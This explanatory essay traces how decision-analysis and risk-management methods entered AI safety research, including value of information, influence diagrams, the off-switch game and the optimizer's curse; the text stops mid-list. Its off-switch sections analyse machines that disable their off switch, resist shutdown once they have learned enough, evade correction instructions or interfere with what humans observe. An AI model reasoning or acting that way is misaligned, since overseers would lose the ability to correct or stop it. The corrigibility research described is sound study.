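# Operations research, decision analysis and risk management in AI safety: what was adopted, what was passed over, and why

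## The three disciplines and how adoption is judged

Operations research, decision analysis and risk management are related disciplines that use explicit, usually mathematical, models to make good decisions and keep dangerous systems within limits. All three were well established decades before AI safety, the research field that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones. AI safety researchers face questions familiar to practitioners of the older disciplines, such as whether to go ahead with something that could fail badly, how much testing is enough, and how large a risk to accept. Engineers, risk analysts and some AI researchers have therefore proposed using methods from those disciplines. Some now appear in company policies and in law, while others have had almost no use. One possible explanation is that AI safety researchers rejected good ideas because they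 came from outsiders. Another is that the ideas did not work for AI, or did not work yet.

### Origins and typical problems

Operations research (in Britain, operational research) is the use of mathematical models, above all optimization, to make operational decisions. A typical problem has a quantity to maximize or minimize and a set of constraints, and the standard output is a plan, such as a schedule, a route or a stock level. The discipline began in Britain shortly before and during the Second World War, when scientists studied how to use the new radar stations more effectively and then turned to other military operations. One of these was RAF Coastal Command's attacks on submarines, in which aircraft dropped depth charges set to explode at 100 feet. Analysts pointed out that a submarine whose crew saw the aircraft late had no time to dive that deep, while a crew that saw it early had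 time to change course, so nobody knew where to aim. After the setting changed to 25 feet, the share of submerged submarines that the attacks sank rose from 1% to 7%. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, trace the discipline's later spread to factories, mines, hospitals and above all transport. They attribute part of its success in transport to the network structure of the problems there, which suits optimization. The methods may therefore work less well on problems without such a structure.

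Decision analysis is a method for choosing under uncertainty. Ronald Howard introduced the term in 1966. He had taken his doctorate under Philip Morse, the American pioneer of operations research. The typical problem is a single important choice with uncertain consequences. An analyst lists the options and their possible consequences, asks for probabilities, asks the decision-maker how good or bad each consequence would be, and ranks the options by expected value. Ralph Keeney, another founder of the discipline, called it a "formalisation of common sense" for problems too complex to handle informally. It aims to help real people, with their known biases, choose more coherently than they otherwise would.

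Risk management means identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and severity, and reducing them to a stated acceptable level. Its output is a list of hazards with those estimates and the measures that would bring the hazards within the acceptable level. It overlaps with safety engineering, which keeps systems such as reactors and aircraft from causing serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantified risk management to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, with a 1975 American study of reactor accidents as the landmark.

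Petropoulos and colleagues distinguish decision analysis from risk analysis by audience. Decision analysis serves a decision-maker who has beliefs and is willing to make trade-offs. Risk analysis informs many parties, who may disagree about facts and values. Advanced AI looks more like a case for risk analysis, since the companies that build it, the governments that regulate it and the people who would bear the harm are not one decision-maker. Mathematical results show that when people's beliefs and preferences differ enough, there may be no coherent way, even in principle, to combine them into a collective choice.

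### One decision, worked through

Suppose a company can release a product now for a profit of $10 million (the figures are invented). Its engineers put the chance of a serious accident at 2%, and an accident would cost $200 million. A safeguard would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Releasing now has an expected value of 10 − 0.02 × 200 = $6 million. Releasing with the safeguard has an expected value of 10 − 2 − 0.005 × 200 = $7 million. The safeguard is the better choice, even though 98 in 100 companies that skipped it would have no accident and would finish $2 million richer than if they had bought it. We can also calculate how wrong an input can be before the advice changes. At these probabilities, the safeguard is worth buying if an accident would cost more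 than about $133 million.

Money may be the wrong measure if an accident would bankrupt the company. In that case, a decision analyst replaces dollars with utilities, using a procedure that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The worst outcome, ruin, gets a utility of 0, and the best, the $10 million profit, gets 1. The analyst then asks the owner to compare a guaranteed $8 million with a gamble between $10 million and ruin, and looks for the odds at which the owner has no preference. If the answer is a 99.5% chance of the $10 million, then $8 million has a utility of 0.995. The expected utility is 0.98 for releasing now and 0.995 × 0.995, or about 0.99, for releasing with the safeguard.

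A risk manager could reject both options. If the regulator's limit is one accident in 1,000 releases, a 0.5% chance of an accident is five times too high, however good the expected profit, and the company must find a better safeguard or hold the product back. An operations researcher would more likely start with fifty products and one safety budget, and look for the way of dividing the money that most reduces total expected loss. All three disciplines need a list of outcomes, a probability for each and a measure of how bad each would be. Jackson and colleagues observe that, for catastrophic risks from AI, experts dispute both the scenarios and the numbers that would go into them.

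### AI safety as a field

AI safety grew out of computer science, philosophy and a few online forums. Computer science had already absorbed a good deal of operations research. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way to solve decisions that come in stages. In Bellman's equation, the value of a situation is the highest total one can get by adding an action's immediate reward to the expected value of the situation that follows. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward, is based on the same idea, and Petropoulos and colleagues treat one of its standard algorithms as an approximate form of dynamic programming. AI researchers therefore already knew about expected value, but they were less familiar with methods for running a hazardous enterprise.

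Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but find that its members often reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They also report, with some disapproval, that more and more people see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The treatment of research on bias and privacy suggests that the field can exclude relevant work from any discipline, while the popularity of the engineering view is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to learn from engineers.

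Since then the field has moved into companies and governments. In 2024 the United States had a government AI Safety Institute, and sixteen AI developers signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Companies have since published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) The European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call on frontier developers to assess the risks their systems pose to society, and such assessments are the standard product of risk management. Jackson and colleagues point out that these texts largely leave the method open. The code of practice under the EU law, for example, asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

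### Proposals on the table by 2015

Before this expansion, when the field was still small, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed and sorted the existing proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means systems that perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They cited blog posts and personal websites as well as journal articles, and thanked users of the forum LessWrong for comments.

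Some proposals were for society to do nothing, set up review boards, watch the world for secret projects, upload human minds into computers so that people could keep up, or ban AGI. Others would restrict a system from outside by confining it to a sealed environment, mixing in test questions with known answers, or leaving tempting resources as traps. A third group would build safety into the system itself by having it learn human values, prove mathematically that its goals would stay the same when it rewrote itself, or pursue goals so easy to satisfy that it would gain little by seizing more resources. For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, human enhancement, confinement, systems that only answer questions, and deliberate weaknesses in a system's motivation. For the long term, they thought value learning the most promising and human-like designs a less reliable alternative.

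The table that closes the survey has no heading for risk analysis or decision analysis. This is weak evidence of exclusion, because Sotala and Yampolskiy did not claim to be exhaustive and nobody may have proposed using these methods. Some of the ideas do appear in the survey. One version of value learning uses the tools of decision analysis, giving the machine a probability distribution over the utility functions that people might have. Richard Posner, an American judge, had suggested a federal board to review dangerous research and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Sotala and Yampolskiy also compared AGI with asteroids. Even a high estimate of the impact rate gives less than a 0.1% chance of a civilization-threatening impact in a century, yet people still think the subject worth studying, and AGI seemed considerably more likely. But the survey mostly uses expected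 value to describe how a machine would choose, and seldom as a tool for the people deciding whether to build one.

AI safety and the older disciplines also had different aims. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that in the long run people would need "the ability to guarantee the safety of freely acting AGIs". Risk managers have the weaker aim of keeping risk below a stated limit, and safety engineers expect any single barrier to fail sometimes, so they add another behind it. Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues had considered that kind of layering for AI. They discussed nesting virtual worlds, so that a system that broke out of one would still be inside the next, and concluded that the idea was not very promising. Unlike a pump or a valve, the adversary they had in mind might be cleverer than the people who built the barriers. Whether that difference justifies setting the older methods aside depends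 on the content of those methods, not on who proposed them.

### What counts as adoption

Adoption here means use of a proposal in AI safety research, company practice or law. Citation alone is not enough, and neither is a legal duty to "assess risk" that leaves the method blank. Four outcomes are possible:

- Adopted with credit: people use the method and name its source.
- Adopted under another name: people use substantially the same method without naming the source, because they borrowed it silently or because they reinvented it.
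- Adopted in altered form: people keep part of the method and drop or replace a part that mattered to how it worked.
- Not adopted: nobody puts it to use, though some may praise it.

A field can credit a method's source and still alter the method. Jackson and colleagues describe an openly acknowledged adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the events that make up an accident. The adaptation uses broad bands of risk instead of precise probabilities from failure records. It belongs under altered form, because losing the precise numbers changes what a regulator can do with the result. Borrowing a method without credit may be unfair to its author but still give the field the method's full benefit.

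### Telling gatekeeping from a flaw

Gatekeeping means excluding a proposal because of who made it or where it appeared, rather than because of a defect in it. Failure to adopt a proposal doesn't prove gatekeeping, since most proposals in any field are never adopted. Five questions help to distinguish gatekeeping from other reasons for not adopting a proposal.

Citations, replies and forum comments can show whether the field read the proposal. If nobody read it, the field did not consider and reject it, although an editor, moderator or funder may have blocked it earlier. The claim that someone blocked it needs a record of a submission and a refusal.

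Published objections to an idea's content can help show whether it was passed over because of a real flaw. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, suggested in 2001 that rewards could teach machines to care about human happiness. Critics replied that such a machine could collect its reward by altering people to be maximally happy, even against their will. Sotala and Yampolskiy record that Hibbard withdrew the proposal. A specific published objection that convinces the author, as this one did, is a sign of a real flaw. An objection to the author's credentials would suggest that the idea was passed over for another reason, while a lack of published objections isn't evidence either way.

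The strongest sign of gatekeeping is that an idea was passed over when an outsider proposed it but succeeded when an insider restated it, provided that the two versions are the same. Often the later version adds a proof, an experiment or an application to current models, and that addition may explain its success.

Did it fail where somebody tried it? A fair trial that went badly outweighs almost any story about prejudice. A clumsy trial proves less.

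One question in judging adoption is whether the experts published where AI safety researchers would read them. If they wrote only for their own journals, they could hardly expect a response on LessWrong and were partly responsible for not getting one.

Explaining how outsiders' proposals fared also requires comparing them with insiders' proposals. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed whole families of proposals from within the field, including reinforcement learning, which they did not consider a workable route to safe AGI. Ten years later, Harding and Kirk-Giannini list reinforcement learning from human preferences among the main techniques for reducing harm from current systems. The old objection may still hold for machines powerful enough to seize control of their own rewards. But insiders' proposals also got harsh reviews, and a harsh review did not prevent a useful technique from being adopted.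 If outsiders' proposals fared no worse, there would be little difference to attribute to the field's habits of funding, publishing and hiring.

### Rival explanations

Missing data is the most obvious alternative explanation. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify in advance how a system will fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Their admission carries some weight because they want quantitative risk models to succeed and brought 22 experts together to work on them. They also distinguish missing data from conceptual disagreement and institutional barriers, which more data would not fix. If missing data is the obstacle, we would expect adopters to keep a method's qualitative steps, drop its numbers, and restore them as test results and incident records accumulate.

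If cost explained adoption, inexpensive methods would spread and expensive ones would stall, whoever proposed them. Commercial incentives can also work against an inexpensive method if it might stop a release. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted early that constraints make a system less useful to its owners, and that each developer may reason that if it does not take a risk, a rival will. If commercial incentives explained adoption, even a respected insider would struggle to get a binding limit accepted, while a method that ends in a reassuring document would meet little resistance.

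Poor translation between disciplines is another possible reason that methods are passed over. Sotala and Yampolskiy used "AGI safety" for the problem of ensuring that machines respect human values, whereas engineers call a system safe when its risk is below an agreed limit. Two people could use the word without noticing that they mean different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the boundaries of a discipline shape what its members are expected to read. Operations research has had a similar problem internally. In his 1979 article "The Future of Operational Research is Past", Russell Ackoff, one of the field's pioneers, complained that its academics and practitioners did not communicate. Petropoulos and colleagues think Ackoff overreacted, but they concede that some university courses still prepare students poorly for practice. If poor translation is the obstacle, a method should catch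 on once someone who knows both fields restates it. But gatekeeping would also lead a field to accept an idea from an insider after ignoring it from an outsider, so someone would have to compare what the two wrote to tell which explanation is right.

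## Value of information and the off switch

The value of information is how much a decision-maker's expected result improves from learning something before choosing. Ronald Howard worked out the idea in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", using the case of a construction company competing for a government contract that goes to the lowest sealed bid. In *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy*, an online retelling of the case, the question is how much the company should pay a spy for the lowest competing bid, leaving aside law and morals. Without the spy, the company may lose the contract by bidding high or give up profit by bidding low. If it knows the rival's price, it can bid just under it, or stay out if that price would not cover its own costs. The most it should pay the spy is the resulting increase in expected profit.

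The same calculation works for the company in the earlier example, whose best option was to release with the safeguard, for an expected value of $7 million. Suppose a perfect test could show in advance whether an unprotected release would end in an accident. In 98 cases out of 100, the company would skip the safeguard and earn $10 million. In the other two, it would hold the product back and earn nothing. The average is $9.8 million, so the test is worth up to $2.8 million. A test whose result could not change the company's choice would be worth nothing.

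For an ideal decision-maker, free information never lowers the expected result. The option that looked best beforehand is still available afterwards, so the decision-maker can always ignore the finding and do no worse. In symbols, with E standing for a possible finding, f for an option and EU for expected utility:

Σ p(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the average result of choosing the best option separately for each finding, and the right side is the result of choosing one option for all of them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) credits the statistician I. J. Good with a proof in 1967 and lists Howard among several people who proved similar results, the earliest in 1931. AI researchers could therefore have learned the theorem without reading any decision analysis. The theorem requires that the information be free and leave the options and preferences unchanged.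 It also requires that the decision-maker maximize expected utility and be certain of revising its probabilities correctly when the evidence comes in.

### Influence diagrams

To calculate the value of information, an analyst needs a model of what affects what, and of what the decision-maker will know when choosing. Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to show both in one picture. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used them in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of the information the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. Decision trees, the older tool, need a branch for every sequence of events, and the Gulf conflicts had too many possible sequences for a tree to be practical.

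*Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) explains the diagrams with a patient who may need heart surgery. Rectangles are decision nodes, here whether to have an angiogram (an image of the arteries) and whether to operate. Circles are chance nodes, for things nobody controls directly, such as arterial disease or a heart attack. A diamond is the value node, which combines length of life, quality of life and cost into one measure of how good the outcome is. A double circle marks a quantity that follows exactly from others, such as the total bill.

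An arrow into a chance node or the value node means that the arrow's source affects that node. An arrow from a fact into a decision node means that the decision-maker will know that fact when choosing. The value of information is the rise in expected value when an analyst adds an arrow from an unknown fact to the decision and solves the diagram again.

### The route into AI

AI had already taken up decision theory once and dropped it. As Henrion and colleagues recount, some early diagnostic programs used Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each disease from a patient's symptoms. One averaged over 90% correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, against 65% to 80% for expert physicians. Enthusiasm still faded in the early 1970s, partly because some of the programs were awkward to use and partly because their mathematics oversimplified diagnosis. Twenty possible diseases can occur in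 more than a million combinations, each needing its own probability, so programmers assumed that a patient had only one disease and that, given the disease, the symptoms were independent. Critics called this "Idiot's Bayes". Systems built from if-then rules replaced these programs, and many builders of the new systems knew little about probability.

Influence diagrams fixed the defect, as did belief networks, a simpler relative with only chance nodes. The analyst draws the dependencies that matter and supplies numbers only for those. The method returned to AI after its supporters had fixed what critics objected to, which suggests that the objection was more than prejudice.

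Several of these supporters worked in both fields. John Breese earned a doctorate in 1987 from Stanford's Department of Engineering-Economic Systems, where Howard taught. In their mid-1980s paper *Exact Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Breese and Samuel Holtzman recommended influence diagrams to people building expert systems. Ross Shachter, also at Stanford, published a method in the journal *Operations Research* for solving the diagrams. Max Henrion later led the company that makes Analytica, influence-diagram software that researchers have since used to study AI catastrophe. Eric Horvitz moved to Microsoft Research and kept publishing in both fields.

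They managed this although Howard and Matheson's founding article had circulated only as a 1981 technical report, which readers had to track down for themselves, as Horvitz (2005) notes in *From the Guest Editor*. The journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005, in a special issue that Horvitz edited. In that issue, the AI researcher Craig Boutilier wrote in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* that its effect had been substantial. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of belief networks, disagreed. He argued in *Influence diagrams* (2005) that the original version had only a mild influence on automated reasoning, because it lacked formal underpinnings. Neither says that AI researchers rejected the idea because of where it came from.

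### Reading incentives off a diagram

Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help people choose well. The most direct use of this work in AI safety is *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which instead uses the diagrams to predict what an AI system will do if training makes it good at its objective. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which every arrow stands for cause and effect. Most of the group worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

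One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for each click. The designers want it to suit the user's interests, but they do not want it to make the user's opinions more extreme so that clicks become easier to predict. The diagram has an arrow from the choice of posts to the user's later opinions and another from those opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to control something as a means to its reward only if the diagram has a path from the decision through that thing to the reward. They call this an instrumental control incentive. The designers can break the path by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward.

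A second example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the model, race affects which high school a student attended, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. An accurate predictor that uses the school as an input will respond to race through it, even if race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs stops this, but adding race would then improve the predictions, which it would not do if the school were still included. This kind of response is unwelcome in admissions, but designers want a system with a shutdown button to respond to whether someone has pressed it.

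Everitt and colleagues cite the decision analysts throughout. They credit Howard's 1966 paper with the value of information. They credit Shachter and Matheson with the value of control, which is what a decision-maker would gain by setting a variable instead of observing it. They also contributed to decision analysis by giving the first correct proof that a known test for the value of information identifies every case that the shape of a diagram can rule out.

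The borrowed concepts needed changing. A decision-maker might value control over the weather, but that does not help predict what the decision-maker will do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) therefore limited incentives to variables that the system can influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) found that this definition still covered events the system could not feasibly bring about, and tightened it. The inventors acknowledge that the finished method shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, handles only one decision at a time, and requires the causal structure to be known already.

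### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the value of information to whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine built to achieve a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They proposed building a machine that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what those are. The group worked at Berkeley with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

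In the game, the machine moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players aim for the best result for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

As an invented example, suppose a machine estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the machine waits, a well-informed human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The human's answer is worth 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 to the machine, so the machine does not disable its off switch.

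Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The result requires the human's choice to be linked to the quality of the action. If the switch were triggered at random, the machine would learn nothing from being turned off and would gain nothing by allowing it.

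"The Off-Switch Game" describes its reasoning as "exactly analogous" to the theorem about free information, but it cites no decision analysts. Its likely source is the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which it cites and which covers the value of information. By then the concept was common knowledge in AI and was no longer credited to Howard. The omission is at most a lapse in credit, since the idea itself was adopted intact.

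### Humans who make mistakes

People sometimes stop a good action or approve a bad one. If the human in the example misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e. This is less than the 2.8 from acting at once when e exceeds 3.2 ÷ 9.2, or about 35%.

| Human's error rate | Act at once | Wait and obey | Hear the answer, then decide |
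|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 2.32 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The last column illustrates a point Neth makes against the analogy with free information. A machine that can ignore the human's answer never loses by asking, but one that obeys gives up that freedom and can do worse as a result. The two columns separate at 35%, the error rate at which a "no" from the human stops changing the machine's view of the action. Up to that rate, the machine does what the human wants because it agrees, but beyond it, a machine free to ignore the "no" would go ahead.

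As the machine becomes more confident that its action is good, less human error is needed to make asking worse than acting. In Neth's example, a digital assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel and estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an owner who never errs is worth 40.5. If the owner errs more than about 1.2% of the time, asking is the worse choice. Misheard words, white lies or self-deception could easily produce that much error.

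Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a machine whose belief about the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The machine's incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

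Here E[π′] measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The incentive is larger when the machine is more uncertain and the human is more discerning, and smaller when the machine strongly favors or opposes the action.

Designers cannot just make the machine very unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less able to do its job. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. A company selling such a machine would therefore have a reason to make it more confident, and so less willing to stop.

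### A machine with nothing left to learn

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. Besides learning what people want from their use of the off switch, the machine can watch them, read what they have written and question them. Once it has learned everything it can, the human's decision to press the switch gives it no new information, and it has no further reason to wait for that decision. A machine that expects to reach this point may even resist being turned off now, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

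In the worked example, if the machine's confidence that the action is good rises from 60% to 99%, acting at once is worth 9.82 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.9. The human's answer is then worth only 0.08, and a human error rate of 0.8% would cancel that gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded in their conclusion that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

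One reply is that this is no loss. If the machine has learned correctly what people want, switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards, and it is unreasonable to expect a rational machine to treat its teachers as infallible for ever. The objectors answer that the machine may finish learning and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical machine designed to serve human preferences that fills the universe with paperclips in what it believes is our favourite colour. More data will not correct the machine if its starting assumptions cannot represent what people value.

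Giving the machine doubts that no evidence could settle would not make it defer to humans, because the human's behaviour would not be evidence either and the machine would have no reason to wait for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine which cannot learn more about its goal behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible goals. The two sides therefore agree on most of the mathematics. They differ over whether anyone can write starting assumptions good enough for the machine to end up with the right values. If someone can, the loss of deference is harmless, but otherwise the machine stops deferring just when people most need it to.

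### A machine built with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) makes this worry precise. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. Carey supposes a 10% chance that programmers have put a plus sign where a minus belongs in the machine's formula for human values. In half of those cases, 5% overall, the mistake makes an action worth −50 to the human look very good to the machine, which takes it whatever the human advises. Those cases subtract 2.5 from the expected value of the game, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, people would do better not to play.

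Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine ignores it. The proof in the off-switch game assumes that the machine interprets people's actions correctly, but this machine interprets them using a wrong formula. It remains uncertain about human preferences, but every possibility it considers favours the harmful action.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the instruction. This makes the game worth 0.9 to the human, until the machine finds a way to avoid the state in which anyone can give the instruction. Rewarding the machine heavily for shutting down makes a sound machine shut down as well, so it achieves nothing. Another fix gives the machine exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on, but this fails if the machine can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

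The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of how often such errors would occur. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, so a guarantee that requires an error-free model covers the cases where they need the switch least. Carey, whose research had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that the theorem holds when the model is right but concludes that it is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Some researchers have suggested that the machine obey for a while and check how well its model predicts human behaviour. Carey replies that a machine protected against some errors will still resist correction when it has others.

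These objections come from specialists and concern what the idea can do. Carey later developed causal influence diagrams with Everitt. In *Human Control* (2023), the two used these diagrams to work out when a value-learning machine will shut down as it should. Two of their conditions are that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows what the human has observed.

### When human and machine see different things

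The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

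| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, which gives an expected value of 1. The expected value rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and has the same goals, because it knows something the person does not. If the person knew everything the assistant knew, the assistant could always defer without lowering the expected value. Between these extremes the results follow no steady pattern, and giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

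*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a related model, that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave that the main conclusions of the off-switch game hold only if human feedback is free. In the first example, a machine would stop asking once each question cost more than 3.2.

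*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the original idea. In its model, the machine estimates a person's preferences from choices the person has communicated. If the person is only partly rational, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences, though uncertainty is not always enough.

Two other papers from 2025 keep the game but change the machine's reason for deferring. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the machine five goals in strict order of priority, with deference first and the assigned task last, and proves that such a machine accepts correction even when it and the human see different things. In *The Oversight Game*, the machine chooses between acting and asking, and it asks because training has rewarded it for asking at the right moments. Neither machine defers for the value of information,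 so both avoid the problem of fully updated deference. But designers must get the priorities or the rewards right, which the off-switch game was meant to make unnecessary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats the original result as sound if the machine's uncertainty is well calibrated, the human is rational enough and no better source of the same information is available.

### Use in working systems

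No deployed AI system is known to accept shutdown because it has calculated what it would learn from a human's decision. To do so, a system would need explicit probabilities over what people want and a procedure for choosing the action with the highest expected value. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a procedure. A language model that stops when told to has most likely learned to do so from examples and rewards. *The Veto Variable* includes an argument from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that this kind of training could make deference stable. That stability would not depend on Howard's theorem.

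Howard's original use of the idea has a longer practical record. Henrion and colleagues list choosing the next test as one of the three basic tasks of a diagnostic system, which must weigh a more accurate diagnosis against the cost of the test. Horvitz reported in 2005 that engineers had used influence diagrams to build and field automated decision-making systems. Causal influence diagrams have an open-source software library, but researchers still use them to study a system's incentives and do not build them into the system.

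## The optimizer's curse and the proposal to stop at good enough

Decision analysts rank options by estimated value and recommend the top one. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (*Management Science*, 2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University's business school showed that people who follow this advice should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, on average, even if none of the estimates is biased.

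Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average because every estimate contains some error, and an option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the analyst happened to overestimate it. Suppose several options are all truly worth 0, and the analyst's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is above 0 on average. The chosen option is still worth 0, so the expected disappointment is the average value of the highest estimate.

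| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Smith and Winkler's own figures stop at ten options, and the same calculation gives the last row.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. If A is the top-ranked option and B is the truly best one, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for B. B's difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's averages zero or more.

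The expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, a mistake that Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced to their simulation. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If every plan for an oil field uses the same mistaken figure for the oil in the ground, the mistake gives no plan an advantage over the others.

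### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before the study. With bell curves throughout, the formula is

corrected value = m + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

Here V is the estimate, m is the average value of options of this kind, τ² is the variance of their true values, and σ² is the variance of the estimation error. The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected value lies to the average. Choosing the option with the highest corrected value removes the expected disappointment.

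The correction can also change the choice. Suppose projects are worth $5 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. Analysts value project A at $9 million in a careful study with a standard error of $1 million, and project B at $11 million in a rough study with a standard error of $4 million. The corrected values are 5 + 0.8 × 4 = $8.2 million for A and 5 + 0.2 × 6 = $6.2 million for B, so A is the better choice. If both studies were equally noisy, the correction would lower both values without changing their ranking.

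The formula needs m, τ and σ, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get them. A company that has drilled hundreds of wells can get reasonable figures from its past results, but a new kind of AI system has no such record.

### From a management journal to Goodhart's law

Luke Muehlhauser, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the idea to LessWrong in September 2011 with the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. He credited Smith and Winkler, repeated the figure of 0.85 and recommended the Bayesian correction. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Optimizer's curse* also quotes their paper and lists Muehlhauser's post as further reading.

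Writers on AI safety then combined the curse with an older observation by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls the combination "Goodhart's curse" and credits Smith and Winkler. A machine that optimizes an imperfect measure of human values will tend to favour actions that the measure overrates.

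In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms:

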